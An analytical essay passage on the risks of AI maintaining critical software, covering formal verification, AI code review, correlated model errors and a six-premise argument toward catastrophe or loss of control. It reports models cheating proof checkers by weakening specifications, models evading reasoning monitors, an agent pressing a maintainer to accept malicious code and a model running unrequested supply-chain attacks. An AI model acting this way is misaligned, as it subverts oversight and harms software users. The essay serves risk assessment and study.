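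**A version that people understand** gives a team a fallback. Somebody must keep applying security fixes and keep it running on current machines, and that person learns the program in the process. Doing this for every program would take too much work, so a team could instead keep a small emergency version with only the essential functions. For the quota checker, this might be a few dozen lines that one engineer could learn in a morning. They would check permissions and let every permitted request through without counting it.

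An organisation can also lengthen *T*. During the Microsoft outage, some staff in Britain's National Health Service switched to paper patient records. This kept part of the service running, though hospitals still cancelled some operations.

**Drills without AI** would measure *R* directly. A team could take a bug that an agent repaired last month, put it back into a copy of the program, switch off the AI tools and time how long people take to restore the service. If six engineers spent a day on this every three months, it would take 24 working days a year. The measured time would probably be too short, since the engineers would know that there was a fault and would have chosen a convenient day. But if it were still 17 hours, the payments company would know that it couldn't meet its eight-hour limit.

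**Using several suppliers** protects against the loss of one company's models. The law firm Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* draws this lesson from the Fable 5 suspension and advises firms not to rely on a single model for anything critical. However, several suppliers can fail at once. *Έπεσαν ChatGTP, Grok, Claude και Gemini*, a Greek news report from insider.gr, describes simultaneous outages at OpenAI, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The coding tool Cursor also went down because it relies on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The cause was unconfirmed, but the report points to shared cloud or network infrastructure. A model on the organisation's own machines would avoid that problem, though it could still share a faulty runtime with the suppliers' models.

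The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires some of this from banks, insurers and most other financial firms. Under Article 28, if a technology supplier supports a critical or important function, the firm must have a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting its business or lowering the quality of its service. The firm must document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house. Article 11 requires firms to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and Article 12 requires them to set recovery time objectives, which are similar to *T*.

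The act has no specific rules for AI maintenance. A bank would first have to decide whether its coding agent supports a critical function, and might conclude that it doesn't if it regards the agent as an office tool. Even if the rules apply, the bank could comply by planning to switch to another AI supplier, without employing anyone who can repair its payment system by hand. Article 30 requires contracts for critical functions to include a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. That would help a bank whose supplier raised its prices, but it couldn't have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, when the order took effect immediately. The act also places no duty on the volunteers who maintain many of the libraries in the bank's software.

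## Whether proofs and AI reviewers can replace human understanding

The strongest reply to the worry about delegated maintenance is that people don't have to understand a fix to rely on it, as long as something trustworthy checks the fix. A maintainer with 3,000 waiting patches would read only a precise statement of what the program must do, and a machine would reject every patch that failed to meet it.

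de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, makes this case. He is the chief architect of Lean, a language for writing programs together with mathematical proofs about them, so he is recommending his own tool. Proofs used to cost too much for ordinary software, and he argues that AI is removing that obstacle. A weaker version of the reply relies on a second AI system to review the patches. A proof checker applies fixed rules and an AI reviewer makes judgments, so the evidence for one says little about the other.

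### How a proof checks a patch

Formal verification needs a specification, a proof and a checker. The specification states mathematically what the program must do. The proof shows that the code does this for every possible input. The checker is a small program that tests whether each step of the proof follows from the earlier ones. An AI system can write the code and the proof without anyone having to trust it, because the checker rejects a proof with a faulty step. De Moura thinks a checker can be written in a few thousand lines of code, so people could audit all of it. Slides from Lean (2026) list several independently written checkers for Lean, so people can run the same proof through more than one.

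Heartbleed, a security hole in OpenSSL that survived two years of code review, came from a missing bounds check. A bounds check is a line that tests whether a program is about to read past the end of its data. A client could send a short message, claim that it was long, and ask the server to send it back. The server trusted the claim and returned whatever lay next to the message in memory, which could include passwords. In outline, the patch looks like this:

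```
reply(message, claimed_length):
    if claimed_length > length(message):
        send nothing
    else:
        send the first claimed_length bytes of message
```

The specification could be "the function never sends a byte from outside the message". The proof has two cases. If the claimed length is greater than the real one, the function sends nothing. If the claimed length is at most the real one, every byte the function sends lies inside the message. These cases cover every possibility, so the result holds for all messages and claimed lengths, including those that no test would try. If the agent had mistakenly allowed one byte too many, the second case would fail and the checker would reject the proof.

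Now suppose the server keeps each message in a reusable block of memory that holds 16,000 bytes, and the specification forbids only reading outside that block. An agent could write a patch that checks the claimed length against the size of the block, and prove that the patch meets the specification. The proof would be valid, but a client that sends three bytes and claims 16,000 would still receive 15,997 bytes left over from earlier customers, because the specification doesn't forbid reading old data inside the block.

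Even the better specification has a gap, because a function that never replies would satisfy it. The specification's author must also require that an honest client gets the whole message back. The checker can't detect this omission, since it only compares the code with the specification. For Google's Service Control, a proof could show that a blank policy never crashes the program, but someone at Google would still have to write the line that lets the request through.

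### Two programs that people verified by hand

seL4 is a small operating system kernel. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its C code meets its specification. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The work took around 20 person-years, including the tools the team built for it. The proof took the compiler, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the hardware on trust. Linux is thousands of times larger, so proof by hand was never a realistic option for it.

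CompCert, by Xavier Leroy, is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. By 2009 it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines, most of them proof. In 2011, researchers tested compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs, and found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers. The blogger kirancodes recalls in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* that they found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation steps but did find some in the part that nobody had verified.

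### Proofs written by AI systems

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine language models formal specifications in Dafny, Lean or Verus, which adds proofs to Rust. They asked for code with a proof that it met the specification. The models usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages between attempts.

| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
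|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do much better. On an older set of 782 tasks, where the code already existed and only the proof was missing, the best result rose from 68 to 89 percent in a little over a year. Progress since then is hard to measure, partly because no benchmark for Lean or Verus has become standard, as *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) points out. Most of the tasks also have solutions of under 100 lines, and few resemble a repair to a large existing program.

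A model can cheat by inserting a command that makes the checker accept an unproved claim, or by rewriting the specification so that any program satisfies it. Bursuc and colleagues blocked both methods. They inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations of the original problem. In roughly a quarter of the sample, the model had correctly proved something other than what people wanted. De Moura's claim that a proof "cannot be gamed" is true once the specification is right and the model can't change it.

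The most impressive case so far is an experiment by de Moura's colleague Kim Morrison. Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean with very little human guidance. The new version passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing and decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. By June 2026, according to Lean's slides, callers could set their own limit in place of the fixed gigabyte. The port of Bun to Rust had no comparable proof.

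The zlib theorem does not guarantee that the library compresses anything, since a program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. The old human-written tests were still needed to show that the library works as intended. zlib also has a clear published standard, and de Moura acknowledges that a database or a distributed system would be harder. Verified fixes to anything as large as Linux or PyTorch are hard to find.

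### What 105 million attacks on the zlib proof found

The blogger Kirancodes tested the verified zlib by having a Claude agent attack it, after removing the proofs and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was supposed to be correct and give up. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran the program 105 million times on altered and hostile input. It found no memory errors in the verified code, although the C version has had such errors for decades.

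It did find two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that opens archive files, and nobody had proved anything about that part. A 156-byte file could list its contents as several exabytes, and the program crashed trying to allocate that much memory. As in Heartbleed, the program used a length without checking it.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code on which every Lean program runs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime set aside 24 + *n* bytes. It computed this sum as a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore got a block of 23 bytes, and the program could write far past the end of the block. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, regardless of what users had proved about their own programs.

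One weekend's attack on one library isn't enough to show how reliable verified software is, but it fits the results of testing CompCert with Csmith. Both turned up bugs only in code that the proofs didn't cover or assumed to be correct. Ken Thompson, who helped create Unix, argued more generally in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" that reading source code gives no assurance if you can't trust the tools that build it. A proof about source code has the same limit, and AI systems now help to maintain compilers and runtimes.

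### How much of the software has a specification

Bursuc and colleagues write that people have formally verified only a "tiny fraction" of all software. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the software that AI systems run on. The known examples of verification are mostly small, security-critical components. Amazon's cloud business has verified Cedar, which decides who may do what in an application, and Microsoft is using Lean to verify its encryption library SymCrypt. De Moura's list of software that should be rebuilt with proofs includes compilers, runtimes, network protocols and core libraries, several of the layers an AI system needs. Linux and PyTorch have extensive documentation and tests, but apparently no complete formal specification.

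A specification can be easier to produce than it sounds. De Moura suggests using a slow, obviously correct program as the specification. An AI system then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. For example, a quota checker that counts requests as simply as possible might fit on a page, and an engineer who understood that page would know what the fast version does.

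For other software, people don't agree on what correct behaviour is. A proof could show that every request, including those with blank fields, reaches a monitor for dangerous requests, but not that the monitor flags the right ones, because somebody has to decide which those are. De Moura acknowledges that a specification for a safety monitor "encodes values, not just logic". He adds that a public specification at least lets people examine those choices. This seems a real advantage over choices buried in code.

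### AI systems as reviewers

Most of the software that AI systems depend on has no specification to check against, so for now the practical alternative to human review is a second AI system that reads the patch. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* on 1,000 known bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs before the merge and missed the rest. Each AI reviewer received the change that introduced the bug and the surrounding code, but was not told that there was a bug. It then listed its findings, with the most serious first.

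The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, listed the bug among its first five findings 71.9 percent of the time, up from 47.7 percent for a model from five months earlier. A review cost about $3 and took ten minutes. Claude found 64.2 percent of the bugs that the human reviewers had missed, which is a strong argument for using it alongside them. The experiment doesn't show that Claude is better than human reviewers, because the way the researchers chose the bugs fixed the human score at about half.

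The AI reviewers did worse on bug fixes, the kind of change that matters most here. Their odds of catching a bug were about half as high in a bug fix as in a comparable new feature. A reviewer that caught 72 percent of the bugs in new features would catch about 57 percent in similar bug fixes. Yang and colleagues suspect that the reviewers concentrate on whether the fix works and overlook what else it breaks. Breaking something else was also the most common fault among the wrong patches that Team Atlanta found.

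The agents' performance also fell by up to 25.5 percent on two large private codebases at one company. Only 23 percent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects. An AI laboratory's internal code is also private, so the results from the private codebases may be the better guide to it. The agents seldom ran the code they were reviewing, and some accepted a misleading description of the change, as human reviewers can.

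AI reviews create work that detection rates don't measure. Claude Opus 5 reported about six findings per review, and someone has to decide which are real. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) proposes measuring the share of comments that are useful as well as the share of bugs caught. In an earlier benchmark, *SWE-PRBench* (2026), models detected no more than 31 percent of issues. However, it tested older models and scored them on whether they raised the same issues as human reviewers, who sometimes comment on matters of taste.

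An AI review does not necessarily help the person who reads it either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study of expert developers in which AI-written reviews drew attention to a larger number of minor problems, but the developers did not find more of the serious ones or save any time.

### Why a second reviewer can miss the same bug

Suppose 100 patches pass their tests and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer that catches 70 percent of wrong patches misses six. If a second and third reviewer are equally good and miss bugs independently, the three together miss about one wrong patch in every 200 patches. But the reviewers might share a misunderstanding that makes them all miss the same six. The second and third reviewers would then catch nothing that the first missed, though each would still score 70 percent on a benchmark.

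Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether programmers working separately make independent mistakes. Engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it. They ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

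Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right result more than 99.9 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed, about ten times as many as expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The students had made some of the same mistakes. For example, a program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Many had also named the same parts of the problem as hardest. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs, and they did not conclude that voting is useless.

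Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), using the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry test. There were 429 inputs that caused two or more programs to fail, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

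Most of the failing programs got the same piece of geometry wrong. They had to find the smallest circle that contains three points, and many instead used the circle that passes through all three, which can be far too large when the points lie nearly in a line. Switching to another company's agent often made no difference. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

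Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But the experiment covered only one task, which is well known and may have been in the models' training data. Team Atlanta also got better results by having an agent choose among several agents' patches.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88 to 91 percent. This was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30 percent when all the programs came from one model. Using a different company's model as the reviewer is therefore worthwhile, but it removes only part of the shared error.

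This is probably because the models learned from much of the same public code and text. The same thing happens outside programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so better models might not solve this problem.

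None of these experiments measured review directly. A model that writes a bug may still recognise it in someone else's code, and a reviewer that sees only the patch and the bug report is somewhat less influenced by the author. But hiding the author's reasoning doesn't remove a misreading that both models would make independently. A hidden test can also fail to catch the misreading if the same model wrote both the patch and the test, as Wu and colleagues point out. The bugs in Yang and colleagues' benchmark date from 2015 onwards, and people must have written many of them. AI reviewers may do worse on patches written by AI, which the benchmark doesn't test.

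Very rare joint failures are even harder to rule out. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can show that failures are independent when software has to be extremely reliable. Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would require running it for about that long, or more than 100,000 years on one machine. Even a project that has measured how often its AI reviewers miss ordinary bugs together can't measure in advance whether they would all miss one bug that matters to every system.

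### What moves to the specification

With a proof, a maintainer can know that a patch meets its stated requirements without knowing how it does so. For this part of an audit, they can read the specification instead of the patch. If agents merge 100 patches a week and the specification changes once a month, a person studies one short text a month instead of about 400 patches. The project can also constrain the agents by blocking any patch without a valid proof and any change to the specification that a named person hasn't approved.

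An AI review replaces much less human understanding than a proof does. It can show a maintainer where to look, but if it finds no problems, there is still no person who can explain why the patch is correct.

Somebody therefore has to understand the specification well enough to notice what is missing from it. For Service Control, that person has to know both what a blank policy means to a customer and how to read the notation, and few people know both. AI may also write the specification. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (Wesselink, 2026), language models develop the specification, code and proofs under human supervision. De Moura suggests that AI could explain specifications in plain language. A reader could test an explanation with concrete cases, for instance by asking whether the specification would allow a reply containing another customer's data and having the checker confirm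 the answer.

Someone also has to know what a proof doesn't cover and what it depends on. In the verified zlib, the proof didn't cover the archive reader, and everything depended on the runtime. These people would need to understand far less code than today's maintainers do, but every proof would rely on that code.

Proofs could make it harder to keep the ability to repair the software without AI. An engineer who can write a three-line patch by hand during an outage may be unable to repair the 70 lines of proof that go with it. The team would then have to wait until the AI is available again or release the patch without its proof, and it would need to have decided beforehand who may release an unproven patch.

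## The argument from delegated maintenance to catastrophe, premise by premise

A team that has to wait for its AI before it can release a patch has a problem, but hardly a catastrophe. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with six premises:

1. AI will maintain most critical software, including the software that other AI systems run on.
2. Some of its fixes will be wrong or harmful and still pass the checks.
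3. People will lose the ability to audit the code or to repair it without AI.
4. No other check will make up for this loss.
5. A serious fault or a hostile change will spread widely.
6. Nobody will correct it before it does catastrophic harm.

Catastrophe here means deaths on a very large scale, or a loss of control that people can't reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and regaining control would be enormously costly or impossible, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). Microsoft's November outage doesn't meet this definition, because engineers restored the service within about a day and no AI system was acting on its own. A much worse accident might not meet it either. If a faulty patch crashed the coding agents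 along with everything else, no AI system would be operating. Carlucci and colleagues' definition would cover that case, since people could no longer reverse an AI-made change in time. Delegated maintenance could therefore end in catastrophe even if no AI system had escaped human control.

### AI will maintain most critical software

People have already begun delegating maintenance of some of the software that AI systems depend on to AI. AI-assisted fixes make up much of the Linux kernel's recent work, and Claude Code runs on a runtime that Claude ported. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives an economic reason to expect more of this. Companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose business to companies that don't if AI makes better and faster decisions. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment". When people expect AI to take over a kind of work,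 companies stop training staff for it and fewer people learn it, sometimes before AI can do it well. The resulting shortage of skilled people then becomes a reason to hand the work to AI.

Large organisations, however, change slowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists institutional friction, cost, and the difficulty of connecting new systems to old ones as factors that may delay adoption even if AI improves quickly. At the company that doubled its pull requests, AI barely raised output in repositories created before 2022. Much of the software in aircraft and power stations was written long before then and has to meet strict safety rules.

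AI will probably write most patches for open-source infrastructure and for the AI companies' own systems. It is much less certain that AI will also decide which patches enter critical software, without a person signing off. StrongDM lets AI make that decision for its own products, but there is little sign yet of anyone doing so for a kernel or a power station's software.

### Some wrong fixes will pass the checks

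Direct measurement already settles this premise. Even with the best agents Team Atlanta tested, about one in five patches that passed the automated checks was wrong. The premise requires only that some fixes are bad, so it holds even though models are improving and people write bad patches too. If agents merge 1,000 patches a week and one in 200 is wrong, five wrong patches enter the code every week.

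But most wrong patches are too minor to cause a catastrophe. Patches that give the wrong colour to pixels at the edge of an image will not bring down a power grid, however many there are. The argument requires a serious fault that goes unnoticed until it has spread, and nobody seems to have measured how often AI produces one. Error rates are an even poorer guide to hostile patches, because attackers design those to pass the checks.

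### People will lose the ability to audit or repair the code

The experiments on programmers' understanding lasted hours, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a longer study from medicine, in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6 percent three months after they began working with it. As professionals, clinicians resemble maintainers more than students do, though spotting a tumour is a different skill from understanding a kernel. The same report describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a mistake when the correction took extra effort. A reviewer with a long patch and little time is in much the same position.

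A 6 percent decline is far smaller than the loss of an ability. Gaps in understanding were normal before AI, programmers do revive abandoned code, and a company that fears losing its experts can pay them to stay in practice. A partial loss seems likely wherever agents write most of the fixes and nobody has to explain them. But the evidence falls well short of showing that people will lose these abilities across critical software in general.

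It would be enough for the argument if, for just a few components that nearly everything uses, people working without AI needed longer to make a repair than society can go without the component. No one seems to have published measurements of this for any such component.

### No other check will make up for the loss

Today this is true of most software. Few programs have a formal specification to prove a patch against, and AI reviewers miss some of the same kinds of errors as the AI systems that write the patches.

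AI can also check far more than people could. After four incidents in which its models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler scan had flagged. Claude found the four incidents again and no others as severe. But finding four known incidents only shows that this process catches incidents like those four, so it is hard to tell what it missed.

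Checks that read a model's written reasoning can also fail because the model may not write down what it is really doing. OpenAI reports that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, which mostly meant that testers had told them to. A maintenance agent that made honest mistakes would have no reason to try to evade monitors, so the finding matters mainly for sabotage.

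As a prediction, this premise is open to doubt because people can act to change the outcome. Specifications and proofs for a few runtimes and update systems, together with staged releases, might protect against many of the worst faults without anyone having to verify all software. It is unclear whether anyone will pay for this work.

### A fault or hostile change will spread widely

Faults already spread widely without AI, as the CrowdStrike update and the Log4j vulnerability showed. But the world's software isn't all alike. The CrowdStrike update crashed only a small fraction of Windows computers and didn't affect Linux or Mac computers. Companies also run different versions of the same program with different settings, so a fault that stops one company's systems may not stop another's.

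This diversity protects less against an attacker that adapts to each target. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network in every run they completed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Such an attacker could find a different way into each network, so it wouldn't need a fault common to all of them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and the test didn't show that a model could get past a capable security team.

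The evidence for this premise is good up to the scale of the CrowdStrike failure. A fault that stopped several operating systems, or several AI companies, for days would be unprecedented.

### Nobody will correct it in time

Google recovered from its outage in hours, Microsoft in about a day and the National Security Agency in three days, and hospital staff kept working with paper records. These outcomes are the main reason to doubt the last premise. Software failures usually interrupt services rather than destroy them, people improvise, and even slow repairs have so far been finished long before large numbers of people died.

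However, the margin could shrink, because comprehension debt lengthens the time people need for a repair and attackers with AI shorten the time available. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, and to be able to isolate and recover compromised systems while critical services keep running. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions in passing that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions have been down for days after an AI-powered hack. A hospital or a water company has less time to recover than a benefits office, which can catch up on late payments.

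This premise has the least evidence of the six. The good record is only partly reassuring, though, because it comes from a time when people could still repair most software themselves.

### Why there is no overall probability

It is tempting to give each premise a probability and multiply:

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

The probability that all six premises are true is the product of six probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises are true. That assumption can raise the later probabilities a lot, because the premises share causes. For example, a flood of security reports pushes maintainers to delegate, leaves them less time for each review, and makes them release patches faster. Multiplying the six probabilities as if the premises were unrelated would probably give too low a figure, and the argument could look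 weak just because it is long. However, a story with six concrete steps can easily feel more likely than it is.

Carlucci and colleagues explain that nobody can properly estimate the factors for loss of control because there is no agreed list of the steps leading to it and no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate. Tests of what models tend to do are still too immature to make up for what is missing. Analysts of cyberattacks, by comparison, have a standard list of the steps an attacker takes and decades of records.

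### Three routes and the premises they need

The formula also allows for only one route to catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it as loss of control. An accident involves neither, and each of these three routes needs different premises.

| Premise | Accident through a shared fault | Deliberate subversion | Slow transfer of control |
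|---|---|---|---|
| AI maintains most critical software | Only the widely shared parts | No, access to one important project could be enough | Yes, and AI does most other work as well |
| Wrong or harmful fixes pass the checks | Yes | Yes | No |
| People can't audit or repair the code | Mainly repair | Mainly audit | Yes |
| No other check makes up for this | Yes | Yes | No, good checks might even speed up the transfer |
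| The fault or change spreads widely | Yes | Usually, though one vital target might be enough | No |
| Nobody corrects it in time | Yes | Yes, and the attacker may resist correction | Yes, because going back costs too much |

The accident would be a larger version of the runtime failure described earlier, stopping hospitals, payment systems and the coding agents on the same day. This route requires all six premises, but only for a few shared components. It depends mostly on the last premise, where the engineers have an advantage because nobody is working against them. The fault stays the same while they study it, and old copies of the software still exist. Offline tools and repair drills would therefore do a lot to keep such an accident from becoming a catastrophe.

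### Deliberate subversion

Subversion needs much less delegation than an accident does. In 2024, a contributor who had spent about two years earning the trust of an overworked volunteer put a back door into XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it because log-ins had become about half a second slower. The attack relied on the trust of one maintainer, and there is no sign that it relied on AI.

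Two AISI findings bear on whether an AI system might try something similar unasked. In July 2026, an agent under test pressed a real open-source maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In a later simulation, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra without its filters against dangerous cyber activity carried out unrequested attacks through other people's software in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

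The July case is good evidence for human review. A maintainer who approved anything with passing tests might well have let the code in. But it is one case, and AISI adds that in several instances the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier. The case also shows that a model can attempt such an attack without being told to, but not how often models would. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

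The simulation didn't test human review, because no real maintainer took part. It is more informative about propensity, meaning how readily a model carries out an attack when it can. Astra completed an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, so the newest model was the most willing or the most able. But Astra's rate comes from a hacking test without the usual filters, and the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, so the rate is not the chance that a coding agent will sabotage its next patch. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both results could be right if Astra behaves better in most situations and worse in a difficult hacking task.

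An AI system that already maintained a project would be in a stronger position than the agent in July. It wouldn't have to win a stranger's trust, any harmful patch would arrive among hundreds of good ones, and a copy of the same model might be reviewing it. To exploit that position, the system would need a lasting aim of its own, and the evidence for that is thin. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that would help an AI system to seek power. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the evidence's quality and direction and is not a probability. Six of the eight properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, got this rating. The evidence leaned slightly the other way for situational awareness, a model's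 knowledge of itself and its circumstances.

The studies covered models released up to mid-2025, and none scored high on whether its results would hold in real use. So the rating reflects weak tests as well as weak signs of danger. Human attackers need no such review of the evidence, because their motive is not in doubt. An attacker who exploits poor review is therefore the better-supported version of this route today.

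### A slow transfer of control

Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to catastrophe that involves no attack and no failed component. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them through votes and purchases, and because these systems can't run without human work. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' labour has a reason to keep those citizens educated and reasonably content. If AI did the work and the taxes came from AI profits, that reason would weaken without anyone intending it. Companies that grew rich from AI could also use their money to shape policy in AI's favour, so a loss of human influence in the economy would spread to politics.

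In the milder outcome, people stay prosperous but have little say in what the economy does. In the worse one, they can't compete with AI systems for land, energy and raw materials, and eventually struggle to meet their basic needs.

Software maintenance would be a small part of such a change, but maintainers have the kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A company that wants to weaken the monitoring of its AI models needs engineers to make the change, and those engineers can object, delay or resign. If agents maintain the monitoring software, the company no longer needs the engineers' consent. Better patches are no defence against this route, because the company could bypass the engineers even if every patch were correct and came with a proof.

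*Signals in the Noise* (2026) likewise describes how loss of control can build up through drift and dependency, without a single event causing it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes another version, in which small disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a critical event triggers the catastrophe. That event could be a software failure that people would once have repaired, in which case the slow transfer would end in an accident.

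Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas historically people have organised, resisted and changed course. Open-source maintainers have already offered some resistance. Most of the AI policies in one survey require a human in the loop, and a Matplotlib maintainer closed a pull request because an agent had submitted it.

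Kulveit and colleagues would answer that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. That is plausible for a company with competitors, but less so for a volunteer project, which has no sales to lose. This route to catastrophe is coherent, but the case for it is almost entirely theoretical, and delegated maintenance alone couldn't cause one.

### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known sceptical view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. "Normal" here means comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but remained under human control. They expect AI's effects to take decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly, and most slowly where mistakes can be fatal. In their view, people don't have to be cleverer than an AI system to control it. Engineers already control powerful systems with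 audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such work to make up a growing share of human jobs. They also think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth using in business.

The point about slow adoption is a good one, but AI-written code can still reach slow adopters through shared software. A hospital may take ten years to let AI change its patient-records system. Meanwhile, an AI agent may be writing patches for an open-source library that the system uses, and those patches reach the hospital with the next routine update. The hospital's caution protects it only if somebody there knows what the update contains.

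Companies also face commercial penalties for failures. Amazon tightened its approval rules after a string of incidents, without a regulator telling it to. But customers punish a company only for failures they notice, and they can't notice that its engineers no longer understand the code. The damage may also fall on others, as it did when CrowdStrike's customers bore most of their own losses. Volunteer maintainers have no customers, so they don't face these penalties.

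Sceptics can add that software might become more diverse. If an agent can write a small library in an afternoon, a company may prefer its own version to the popular one, and a fault in the popular library would then reach fewer systems. But it is doubtful that the new versions would fail independently, since models tend to make the same mistakes.

Perhaps the most important objection is that AI maintenance could lower the total risk. The alternative to an AI patch is often an open security hole, and attackers have AI as well. Suppose, for illustration, that unpatched holes cause 100 incidents a year at $10 million each, or $1 billion in total. AI maintenance cuts this to 40 incidents, or $400 million, but adds one shared failure every 50 years that costs $20 billion, which also averages $400 million a year. The average yearly cost falls from $1 billion to $800 million, while the worst single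 event becomes 2,000 times as expensive. A society that could absorb a $20 billion loss should accept this trade. But if people couldn't recover from the shared failure, average cost would be the wrong basis for comparison.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept that AI writes some bad patches and that maintainers have too much to read. They disagree about whether people will get a warning in time. A sceptic expects failures to start small and each one to bring back some human review, as happened at Amazon. A proponent expects people's skill and understanding to decline while everything works, so the first clear warning could be a failure that people can no longer repair.

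| Question | What should worry a sceptic | What should reassure the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Can people still repair shared software without AI? | Experienced maintainers fail realistic drills at several major projects | They keep passing as AI's share of the patches rises |
| Do companies restore human checks after failures? | Companies cut review, have serious failures and still don't bring it back | Most companies that cut review too far reverse course |
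| Do faults stay contained? | One AI-written fault stops several AI companies or operating systems for days | AI-written patches multiply, and the largest outages don't grow |
| Will agents sabotage software they maintain? | An agent tries it in ordinary work, with its safeguards on | Independent audits of ordinary work find no attempt over several years |
| Does AI maintenance lower total risk? | Small incidents become rarer, but severe ones become more common | Both become rarer |

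Both sides expect a few years without incident, so such a period wouldn't settle the disagreement. A repair drill takes a day and could change minds on either side before anything goes wrong. Sabotage is much harder to test for. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties under realistic conditions without taking irresponsible risks.
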